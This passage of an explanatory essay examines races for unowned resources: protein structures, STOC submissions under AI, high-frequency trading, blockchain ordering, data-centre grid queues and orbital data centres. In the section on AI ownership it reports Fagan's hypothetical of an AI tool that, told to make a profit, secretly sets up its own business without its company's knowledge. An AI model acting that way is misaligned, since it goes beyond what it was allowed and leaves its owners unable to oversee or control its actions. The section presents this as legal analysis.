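The scientists grow a crystal of the protein, mostly by trial and error. They fire X-rays at it and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern, adjusting the model until they think it is good enough. Spending more time on the crystal or the model usually makes the structure more accurate. Most journals require scientists to deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited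 the structure. It also calculates or checks several measures of accuracy itself.

Hill and Stein estimated how attractive each protein would have looked to a scientist before starting work. They used what was already known about it, such as its type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure in its first three years. The predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, but proteins with a higher predicted rank were more likely to attract rivals. Almost 10 percent of structures around the 90th percentile of the predicted ranking were in a race that was still on when both teams had deposited their work, compared with about 6 percent around the 10th percentile.

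Scientists worked faster and less carefully on the proteins they most wanted to understand. They finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, measured from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the result. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the median to the 25th percentile.

The difficulty of those proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. Allowing for protein size, which strongly predicts accuracy, reduced the gap by only a tenth. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist, so it did not arise only because careless scientists chose popular proteins.

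Their best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and were mostly outside the race. Only 19 percent of these groups' structures appeared in journals, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. The groups finished more than a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom had a paper to write, so their overall speed is weak evidence about racing. A more useful comparison is between each kind of team's most attractive proteins and its other work. Ordinary laboratories spent less time on the most attractive proteins, while the structural-genomics groups spent slightly more.

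Ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups did work of similar quality on the least attractive proteins. Quality fell in both as the proteins became more attractive, but it fell more in the ordinary laboratories. The structural-genomics groups may have declined because the attractive proteins were harder or because these groups also cared a little about being first. After subtracting their decline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made ordinary laboratories finish the attractive structures more than four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the quality figure conservative.

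They also ran a survey experiment. Structural biologists told to imagine that a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish a project, while those told a rival was likely said 11 months. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks. Scientists in nine other fields gave broadly similar answers, though only about 8 percent of those contacted completed the survey, and people may not do what they say they would.

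### Doing the work twice

Rushed work does little harm if others can easily add to it. Hill and Stein give the example of a naturalist who publishes a survey of 350 bird species instead of 700. Someone else can add the missing species without repeating anything. But improving a poor protein structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. If a careful structure takes a year and a rushed one six months, doing the rushed one first and the careful one later takes a year and a half.

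Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The upper figure attributes every repeated structure to racing, which seems too much, since some teams presumably repeated the work for other reasons, such as better equipment. The lower figure includes only repeats that brought a full improvement in quality, at an assumed cost of $80,000 per structure. Even that is more than the nearly $1 billion that the United States spent on its structural-genomics program.

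Neither figure includes the cost of delays to other research. Depending on the measure, 35 to 45 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were less accurate than the minimum one researcher proposed for designing drugs. Racing did not cause all of these shortfalls. But when Hill and Stein matched the structures to DrugBank, a database of drugs, they found fewer drugs aimed at proteins whose best available structure was poor.

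Structural biologists once had a custom that limited races to solve a protein's structure. A team that had grown a crystal would announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone. This was close to what Kitch wanted from patents. It suited the work because the main uncertainty was whether anyone could grow a crystal. Having several teams try made success more likely, but after one had succeeded, a second added little. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

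### What second place is worth

The pressure to rush depends on how much worse it is to come second. Economists who model patent races often assume that the winner takes everything. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this on 1,611 races in which both teams had deposited the same structure before either result became public. Since both teams had finished the work, any difference in how their papers fared should mostly reflect whose result came out first. The more prestigious teams did not consistently win, which makes the comparison more convincing.

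The second paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the first, which gave it 44 percent of the pair's total. It was only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most of the loss in citations came from this difference in journals. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the second paper received only 4 percent fewer citations.

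Citations to a losing scientist's later work fell by 20 percent on average, but by 34 percent for novices. Credit also depended on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, even though the contest is supposed to reward whoever is first.

These figures probably understate the harm to teams beaten at an earlier stage. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after a rival's had come out. Teams beaten before they had deposited a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit it, often because they added new analysis to make their paper worth publishing.

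Scientists also seem to fear losing more than they should. In another survey, 822 structural biologists expected a paper that lost the race to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. They put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. If this fear makes them rush, telling them the true figures might slow the race a little at almost no cost.

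Some journals have gone further and promised not to reject a paper just because a rival published first. A computer simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* supports this approach. Rewarding only the first result pushed the simulated scientists toward smaller and less reliable studies, and a larger reward for second place weakened this effect. Making each study harder to set up also weakened it, which suggests that racing could get worse as research gets easier.

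### When AI makes claims cheap

AI has recently made some mathematical research much easier. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the famous Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some computational problems. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Someone can now have a valid claim to a result without being able to explain it.

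This is a problem for STOC, one of the most important annual conferences in theoretical computer science. It received about 800 submissions for 2025 and again for 2026. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even with the limits in place.

The resource under pressure here is reviewers' time. The committee has 99 members, so 1,665 submissions come to about 17 per member, up from 8, and each paper normally needs several readers. An author who submits another paper uses some of that time without paying for it.

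The rules for 2027 make it harder to stake a claim. STOC allows each author at most five submissions and requires authors to put their names on their papers and post them publicly before the deadline. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. One of them must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The committee may therefore review fewer than 1,665 papers.

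These rules also have drawbacks for honest authors. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, warns that the limit could hurt students whose adviser works on many papers, and that judging talks could hurt non-native English speakers. Authors could once submit a preliminary result and extend it before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on it. Now rivals can read it at once, so some authors may hold their work back.

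The list gives only titles and authors, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed to the increase. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that young researchers were already publishing many more papers before AI, often with as little in each as a conference would accept, because departments count papers. The 2027 meeting is also part of a larger group of conferences, which may have attracted some authors.

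Still, a slow change in habits can't easily explain why submissions stayed near 800 for two years and then doubled. Submissions to two other theory conferences also grew in a year, by 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS, and submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tripled to 60,000. AI is probably the main cause, though not necessarily because it wrote the extra papers. Researchers also have a reason to submit now if they fear that a rival with a good model will get the result first.

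A limit on submissions per author does not limit the total, since more people can submit. It may also push papers to other conferences, much as fishing crews moved to species without quotas. ICLR limits authors to 20 papers each, and newcomers to the field to one. A group of theory faculty has proposed reducing the reward for extra papers instead. Under their guidelines, which Fortnow recommends, hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. A fourth paper would then do little for a candidate's chances, however easy it was to produce.

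## Financial trading: races run by machines

Financial exchanges have long dealt with trading firms that use machines to make claims with almost no effort, as authors can now do with AI at STOC. The firms' programs race one another many thousands of times a day. The exchanges' computers record who won each race and by how many millionths of a second, so the records are more complete than those of any other race for unowned things.

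A fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trades in New York, and futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. For example, a trading firm might have a standing offer in New York to sell 1,000 shares of the fund at $400.00. If the futures price jumps and each share is then worth $400.05, the firm's offer is out of date, or stale. The first program to reach the exchange can buy at the old price and gain $50.

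The firm that made the offer may see the jump as soon as its rivals do, and its program races to cancel the offer. But the exchange processes messages one at a time. If ten equally fast firms react, one cancelling and nine trying to buy, the seller loses the race nine times out of ten. To cover such losses, firms set their buying and selling prices further apart, which makes trading more expensive for other investors.

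### Faster races for the same prize

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied data from this pair of markets for 2005 to 2011. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that they found the median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one stayed about the same.

The economist John Cochrane explained on his blog, The Grumpy Economist (2014), that profit per opening essentially measures how wide the price gap is, regardless of how long it lasts. The gap depends on how far the price jumps in the other market, so a faster program changes who gets the money without changing the total. Budish and his coauthors estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year.

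Trading firms spend money on ways to reach the prize first, such as microwave links between cities and computers placed beside the exchange's own. The prize stays the same size, whereas in Barzel's race for land, rivals destroy the prize by claiming it too early. A trading firm that buys a faster link gains only until its rivals buy one too, like the fishing crews with their bigger engines.

Trading on economic news shows a similar pattern. According to *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016), prices respond to surprises in official announcements within five milliseconds. The response had become faster in recent years, but profits had not risen. They were also fairly small, at roughly $19,000 per announcement in the S&P 500 fund and $50,000 in the futures.

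### What London's records show

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so for years researchers could see who won these races but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this by using every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included the exchange's replies to firms that were too late. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

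The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four coincidences a day that could look like a race. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), though the average lead was 79. The races took up 0.043 seconds a day for each stock, yet accounted for 22 percent of trading volume. In about 4 percent of races, the first message to arrive lost because of small random delays inside the exchange.

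Six firms won 82 percent of the races. Four of them mostly took other traders' stale offers and rarely made offers of their own. About a third of the volume in races came from these four trading against firms outside the top six.

The average race was worth only about £2, and around a fifth of races lost money for the winner, but together they were worth about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets (with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. The races cost investors around 50 pence on every £10,000 traded, which is trivial for an ordinary saver but matters to large investors.

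The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount wasted. In the simple contest described earlier, six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of the prize. But the study did not measure what firms spent on speed, and firms with a lasting advantage may keep more of the prize. The worldwide figure is also extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange, so it is rough at best, but it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, where firms race too.

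### Trading in batches

Budish and his coauthors proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the matching trades at a single price. A lead of 10 microseconds then matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. Otherwise the seller has time to cancel. Even if the seller doesn't cancel in time, rival buyers have to compete on price, which pushes the fund's price up toward $400.05, so most of the $50 goes to the seller.

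In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would also make markets more stable. They wrote that continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast, whereas batching gives them time to catch up.

The London data are strong evidence that latency arbitrage, the technical name for this kind of trading, is widespread. Some in the industry denied that there was much to fix. Bill Harts, who ran a lobbying group for high-speed traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth" in 2016.

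A better objection is that speed protects the firms that make offers. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites an argument by the economists Jovanovic and Menkveld that fast traders are more willing to trade with buyers and sellers who arrive at different times, because they can update their prices before anyone takes advantage of outdated ones. This is a good reason to prefer fast computers to slow ones, but it doesn't show that saving another microsecond helps once everyone has fast computers. In London, a cancellation won only about 10 percent of the races, so speed was mostly helping firms take stale offers.

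Stock exchanges have been slow to adopt the idea. In early 2019, all 13 American stock exchanges still used continuous trading. Several exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange, proposed speed bumps instead, short delays meant to protect stale offers. Exchanges may have a financial reason to keep the race going. According to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of a talk by Budish, they make money from data and speed rather than from trading fees.

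### Bidding for a place in a block

Even when a market groups trades into batches, traders can still race one another if the trades in each batch are carried out one after another, as on blockchains. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain, adding one block of transactions at a time. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a block every 12 seconds. Some of its users trade on decentralized exchanges, which are programs that hold a stock of two currencies and set a price by formula. When the price moves on an ordinary exchange such as Binance, the program's price is out of date until somebody trades with it. The first such trade in the next block gets the best price, so bots compete for that position.

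At first the bots bid against each other in public. Transactions waited in an open queue, and the miners who assembled the blocks generally took those with the highest fees first. A bot that detected a rival's bid could resubmit its own with a slightly higher fee, and the rival could do the same, until the block closed or the trade was no longer worth it. Losing transactions could still end up in the block, where they took up space and failed.

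Most of this bidding is no longer public. Bots now send their trades privately to specialist firms called builders, along with a payment for a good position. The builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have theirs used. The highest bid goes to the validator, the participant the network has picked at random to publish the next block. *SoK* (2026), a survey of profits from transaction ordering, quotes an estimate that private channels now carry 80 percent of transactions.

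In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) examined 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025 that exploited price gaps between Ethereum and ordinary exchanges. They estimated that nineteen trading operations made $233.8 million from these trades, of which they paid about 61 percent to builders. The researchers could not see the half of each trade that took place on an ordinary exchange, so they inferred its price from market data.

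These payments are a transfer rather than waste, like the proceeds of a land auction. But the auction did not keep the market open to many competitors. The three largest traders took about 73 percent of the revenue over the whole period and about 90 percent by early 2025. One of them, SCP, belonged to the same group as a leading builder. It paid builders $57.4 million of its $71.1 million in revenue and kept $13.7 million, though some of the payments presumably stayed within the group. A much smaller trader with no such tie kept almost as much, $11.8 million.

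Block building is concentrated too. On BNB Smart Chain, another large blockchain, a small group makes 87 percent of the blocks that come from builders, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026). Builders with that much of the market between them could charge more or keep out transactions they dislike.

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has tried selling priority directly. About once a minute it auctions an express lane, and the winner can get its transactions in ahead of everyone else's. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) covers 494,608 of these auctions up to April 2026. Three firms won 99.74 percent of them. Two increasingly bought access from the third instead of bidding against it, which reduced what the network earned. Nearly a third of the express-lane transactions failed, and the auctions did not reduce the number of useless transactions on the network.

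### When a failed attempt costs almost nothing

On networks with very low fees, a bot may not need to find a profitable trade before it submits a transaction. It can send a stream of transactions that each check for a price gap when they run and stop if there isn't one. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, measured this on Base, another network built on Ethereum, and counted 21.4 million successful trades and 986 million failed attempts from June 2025 to February 2026.

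| How the bot finds a trade | Successful trades | Failed attempts | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trade before submitting | 7.7 million | 23.6 million | 3 |
| Checks only the route it will use | 8.8 million | 27.6 million | 3 |
| Searches widely while running | 4.9 million | 934.3 million | 192 |

Bots that searched for trades while running made less than a quarter of the successful trades but used 20 percent of the network's capacity. They paid a fee for each failed attempt, but it was tiny and did not make up for crowding out other users.

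In July 2025 Base began dividing its two-second blocks into slices of 200 milliseconds. This put the searching bots at a disadvantage, because their bulky transactions are harder to fit into the early slices. The number of these bots fell from 782 in the four weeks before the change to 157 in the four weeks after it, though some of that decline had begun earlier, as a boom in certain tokens faded. But the number of bots was a poor measure of how much racing was going on. The remaining bots each tried far more often, so the number of failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million.

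A rush followed in September, when two new tokens created price gaps that few bots were yet set up to exploit. Over four weeks, 464 searching bots appeared and disappeared, most within a week. Together they made 106 million failed attempts.

Charging for attempts seems to have worked better. Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and had raised it 25-fold by late February. Searching bots fell from 22 percent of active bots to about 8 percent. Bots that made many attempts for small gains tended to disappear, but those whose successes were valuable enough could survive. Wu and Öz found that failed attempts took up a smaller share of the network's capacity after the changes. Other things were happening in the market during those months, so the fee may not explain all of these declines.

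These markets suggest that races continue when the claimants are automated. Automation can make each attempt so cheap and fast that a prize of £2 is worth racing for, and it lets hundreds of new claimants enter within days. But the programs are narrow. Their owners decide how much to spend on speed, and each prize is an existing price gap that is the same size whoever takes it. The bots don't choose new goals or negotiate with rivals to stop racing. An AI agent that could do these things might race less or might find more things to race for, and trading data can't show which.

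### Who owns what an AI agent captures

When a trading bot buys shares, the firm that runs it owns them. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) asks what should happen when the software is more independent. In his example, a company builds an AI tool to look for gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without the company's knowledge, the tool sets up its own business and sells medical software based on what it has found. Existing American law probably would not allow a business with no people behind it, so Fagan assumes the law has changed.

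He argues that the business and its profits should still belong to the company. His argument relies on accession, the legal principle that a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Without this rule, companies would have less reason to build useful tools. If courts accepted the argument, anything unowned that an agent captured would belong to the agent's owner, and the race would still be between owners.

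Accession has replaced first possession online before. Internet domain names originally went to whoever registered them first, and speculators registered famous brand names to sell them to the companies that owned the brands. American courts began to side with the trademark owners, and Congress confirmed this in a 1999 law.

Fagan would keep first possession for AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner, perhaps because the owner lost track of them or hid the connection to avoid tax. An untraceable system on one firm's private server should go to that firm. One running in the cloud should go to the first person to decrypt it and take control, so that somebody soon becomes responsible for its taxes and any harm it does. Governments or charities could offer a bounty for capturing systems that are malicious or worth less than the cost of capture.

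Fagan acknowledges that a race to capture these systems would duplicate effort. He considers the rule efficient as long as the benefit of capture exceeds the cost of the competition. However, the rule does not guarantee this, and a larger bounty would attract more spending.

The rule could also encourage people to break into systems that do have owners. Anti-hacking laws currently forbid this kind of capture, and Fagan suggests changing them to allow it for untraceable AI. But before breaking in, a hunter may not be able to tell whether a system has no owner or just one who is hard to find. Fagan thinks a system that takes a long time to trace would probably count as unowned again, so an owner who acts too slowly could lose it to an intruder.

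## Grid connections for AI data centres

Requesting a grid connection is cheap, so developers of AI data centres submit far more requests than they expect to succeed, much as bots on Base did with trades. Some utilities have responded by making requests more expensive.

A large data centre can draw several hundred megawatts, so before connecting one, the utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load. Utilities traditionally did these studies in the order that requests arrived, and each study assumed that developers would build the earlier projects. Suppose a substation has 300 megawatts to spare, and a developer with no firm plans requests all of it. A month later, another developer with land and money ready asks for 200 megawatts and learns that it must wait years for a new line. The first developer has taken possession of the spare capacity just by filing a paper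 claim, meaning a claim that holds a place with no firm plan to use the resource.

Even serious developers have good reasons to apply early and to several utilities. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, notes that a very large data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, while getting a connection has taken years. A developer therefore has to apply long before it knows whether it will build, and it can't tell which utility will have power first. Suppose it needs 500 megawatts by a certain date, and each utility independently has a 30 percent chance of delivering by then. Applying to five utilities instead of one raises its chance of getting power in time from 30 to 83 percent. The five utilities then count a total of 2,500 megawatts of demand, although the developer will use at most 500.

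Requests for power can far exceed both a grid's peak demand and what customers have firmly committed to use. In mid-2025 Oncor, the largest power-line company in Texas, had 552 requests from large customers. Data centres alone accounted for 186 gigawatts, six times its system's peak of 31. American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in 11 states, had 190 gigawatts of raw requests, according to S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025). Customers had made firm commitments for only 24 gigawatts of that by 2030.

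Nobody knows how many of these requests are duplicates. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has no queue of its own for large customers and relies on figures from utilities. For its 2027 forecast, PJM (2026) required utilities to ask customers whether they had made the same request elsewhere, but customers have little reason to admit that they have.

Paper claims are requests to connect projects that nobody will build. They waste engineers' time and delay customers who are ready to connect. If a utility treats these requests as real demand, it may also build lines that its other customers end up paying for.

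### AEP Ohio's new terms

The utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023, saying its transmission lines could not carry them. About 50 customers eventually asked for more than 30 gigawatts in total. Peak demand from all the company's customers had been between 8 and 10.5 gigawatts in recent years, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

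In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a tariff, or set of prices and terms, for new data centres of 25 megawatts or more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* requires developers to own, lease or have an option on a specific site. They had to pay a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000 within 45 days or lose their place. After AEP Ohio studied a project and offered a contract, the developer had 60 days to sign.

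| Date | What developers had to do | Load remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | File a request | More than 30 GW |
| September 2025 | Control a site and pay for a study | 13.0 GW at 36 sites |
| February 2026 | Sign a contract with minimum payments | 5.6 GW |

AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a set of slides for PJM, puts the original Ohio queue at 38 gigawatts, so the total fall was between 81 and 85 percent. The table excludes another 12.2 gigawatts that data centres had contracted for before the tariff took effect.

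The contracts commit a developer to much more than the study fee does. They last for a build-up period of up to four years, plus eight more years. After the build-up, a data centre that contracts for 500 megawatts must pay demand charges on at least 425 megawatts (85 percent), even if it uses far less. It can't leave until five years after the build-up, and if it leaves, it owes another three years of minimum charges. Unless it has both a strong credit rating and a lot of cash, it must also provide a guarantee or collateral worth half the minimum charges for the whole term. A developer that cancels before the connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, must repay everything AEP Ohio spent on building the connection.

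These terms are a compromise. AEP Ohio originally asked that data centres pay for 90 to 95 percent of their projected demand for ten years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*.

The tariff also discourages customers from claiming capacity in order to sell it. A customer can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but both sides must declare that no money has changed hands beyond certain transfer costs. The drawback is that capacity, unlike halibut quota, can't easily move to whoever values it most.

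### Paper claims or real demand?

AEP Ohio believes the tariff removed speculative projects, as intended. One of its directors called them "tire kickers" (Tomich 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*).

The fee and the contract remove different kinds of project. Suppose a developer would make $50 million if it built a data centre. If staying in the queue costs $100,000, the developer will pay as long as its chance of building is above 0.2 percent. Suppose instead that it must sign a contract that will cost it $100 million if it doesn't build. It will sign only if its chance of building is above two-thirds.

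The 36 sites that remained averaged about 360 megawatts each, and a $100,000 fee is almost nothing for a project of that size. Most of the 17 gigawatts or more withdrawn when the fee came due therefore probably had no real project behind it. But developers already knew what the contracts would require, so some with real plans may have withdrawn then because they knew they would never sign.

The next fall, of 7.4 gigawatts, is harder to interpret. Ten projects that each have an even chance of going ahead would produce about five data centres, but in the example none of the ten developers would sign the contract. The contract would therefore deter real demand, since none of them had made a paper claim. Whether that is a loss depends on what a failed project costs everyone else. If it leaves $100 million of unused power lines, the developer ought to bear that risk. If the minimum payments are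 higher than the real cost, the tariff deters projects worth building.

A project's location also seems to have mattered. According to figures in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*, about half the load that developers paid to have studied in central Ohio ended in a contract, compared with a quarter elsewhere in AEP Ohio's territory. Perhaps the developers who had waited out the moratorium in central Ohio were more committed.

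The moratorium also makes the original 30 gigawatts a poor baseline. For 28 months, developers in central Ohio could ask for power but not get a new connection, and some had presumably built elsewhere by the time AEP Ohio asked them for money. A fresh count might have been much lower even if AEP Ohio had not asked for any.

Large projects have kept coming to Ohio since. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026) reports that AEP's contracted new load doubled to 56 gigawatts between October 2025 and February 2026, and that Ohio accounted for 3 gigawatts of the increase. About 23 of the 28 new gigawatts were in Texas, and some of those projects may have moved there from Ohio. In March, AEP Ohio (2026) announced plans to supply a 10-gigawatt campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant at Piketon. The developer, SB Energy, committed to paying $4.2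 billion for the new transmission lines. The federal government backs that project, so it doesn't show how ordinary developers respond to the tariff.

### Opposite objections

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members also buy a lot of power, has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. It objects to a utility singling out one kind of business, and it denies that the tariff reduced demand. According to its president, AEP used the 30-gigawatt figure in the media but never in its planning, so the smaller total has not changed what AEP tells PJM. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, so an inflated demand forecast can raise other customers' bills now.

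AEP's slides partly support the manufacturers. According to the slides, AEP counts a new load in its forecast only if the customer has signed a contract or a letter of agreement. Yet the September 2025 forecast included 11.1 gigawatts from Ohio projects whose developers had only paid for a study. AEP got this figure by multiplying the 13.0 gigawatts by the 85 percent minimum. Five months later, developers had signed for about half of the 11.1 gigawatts, and AEP Ohio then told regulators that it would use the lower figure for transmission planning. In the slides, these projects don't start drawing power until 2031, so including them probably did more to distort plans for new lines than to raise current bills.

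Aswin Prabhakar of the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, wants the court to overturn the tariff for nearly the opposite reason. In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*, he argues that the demand is real and that the terms push data centres to leave the state or build their own gas plants. He puts the cost of electricity at $39 to $56 per megawatt-hour from a large gas plant on the grid and $67 to $112 from smaller on-site turbines. He argues that the 85 percent minimum and the 12-year term shrink or eliminate the grid's usual cost advantage.

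The minimum gives a reason to build a gas plant mainly to developers who are unsure how much power they will need. It adds nothing to the bill of a data centre that uses at least 85 percent of its contracted capacity. One that uses half its contracted capacity would pay for 1.7 times what it used. Even if that applied to its whole bill, and not just to demand charges, grid power would cost it $66 to $95, which is still a little cheaper on average than power from on-site turbines.

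Delay seems a better explanation for on-site plants. Prabhakar reports that a turbine can be running in 12 to 18 months, while a grid connection takes four to five years. The second figure comes from a study of power plants waiting to connect, not data centres. If data centres wait close to that long, a firm in a hurry might choose gas with or without the tariff. Removing paper claims should shorten the wait.

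Prabhakar also cites Indiana as more welcoming, but its tariff has an 80 percent minimum. He notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed agreements for major projects there, which suggests that large developers can accept such terms. His warning that households will pay for lines after data centres leave applied at least as much under the old rules, when a developer could file a request without committing to anything.

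His argument about monopoly is more persuasive. A developer in AEP Ohio's territory can't get a grid connection from a competitor, and after a two-year moratorium developers had no bargaining power. Without a competing offer for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the 85 percent and 12-year terms reflect the company's costs or its market power.

### From first-come to first-ready

Applications for projects that existed only on paper had already clogged the queues to connect new power plants. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, issued Order No. 2023, which required grid operators to replace first-come, first-served queues with "first-ready, first-served" ones. Grid operators now study plants in groups. Developers have to show that they control a site and put down larger deposits, and they may face a penalty if they withdraw.

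A first-ready rule moves possession closer to actual use. This fits Lueck's argument that the law tends to award possession at the point where claimants differ most, since anyone can file a form on the first day but fewer can show that they have land and money. The rule could also start a new race, in which developers secure land early to look ready.

Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade group, found that grid operators had made real progress on generator interconnection reforms by June 2026. But the group did not yet have evidence that operators were processing requests any faster (Howland 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*).

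A federal rule for data centres is harder to write because the states regulate retail sales of electricity. In June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. It left the states to set retail rates and decide where to put power plants. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that the Trump administration had wanted FERC to do more.

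In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have sometimes cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

All six operators filed new proposals between November 13 and 19. PJM wants to study power plants and large customers together, in one year instead of two, and to require money and proof of readiness earlier. It has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. If FERC agrees, the process will not start until late 2027, and the first projects will not finish it until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026).

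Other operators propose fees. New England's grid operator would charge $50,000 plus a $150,000 deposit for the study, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). Gayed reports that MISO, whose grid covers much of the Midwest, wants to charge a nonrefundable $250,000 fee. Judging by AEP Ohio's experience, fees like these will remove the most speculative claims but leave many doubtful ones. MISO would also make customers pay for grid upgrades even if they never build, which should deter speculative claims much more than the fees would.

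Several of the proposals also let customers accept a less reliable supply. In PJM, data centres on the new flexible services would have to cut their use within five minutes when told to. A data centre that failed to do so would be suspended from the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end its service. Elsewhere, the cuts would begin when the price of power passed a set level, ranging from $25 per megawatt-hour on the central plains grid to $250 in New England. Data centres that can pause some of their work would then have less need to compete for capacity that is always available.

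States are setting their own terms. Regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have approved tariffs for large customers of AEP's utilities, according to Utility Dive. In August 2026 Ohio's utilities commission ordered that any data centre returning to AEP Ohio's default power supply must give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the electricity bought for it.

These fees would do little to stop a developer from filing in several regions at once. Five requests at MISO's proposed price would cost $1.25 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large data centre. Contracts like AEP Ohio's would be a stronger deterrent, because a developer that signed five and built only one data centre would still owe money on the other four.

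## Orbits for AI data centres

Some companies hope to avoid the limits of the grid by putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels can work almost continuously. In *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, Marcia Smith (2026) cites a list of nine companies with such plans. These data centres still need radio frequencies to communicate with the ground and orbits clear of other satellites. A company can apply for frequencies years before it has anything to launch, so paper claims are a problem here too.

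### Frequencies and orbits

Two satellites that use the same frequency over the same area can interfere with each other's signals. Governments therefore file plans for new satellites with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, on behalf of the companies that will run them. Whoever files first has priority for some frequencies, while operators have to work out how to share the others. The ITU can't enforce its rules itself, so it relies on national regulators to do so.

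In the United States that regulator is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC holds that an ITU filing gives a company no right to any frequencies until the FCC has licensed the satellites. It has usually handled large constellations in processing rounds. Companies in the same round share the frequencies on equal terms and have priority over companies in later rounds, so a company gains nothing by filing a day before the others but loses priority if it misses the round. Batch auctions would work similarly on stock exchanges.

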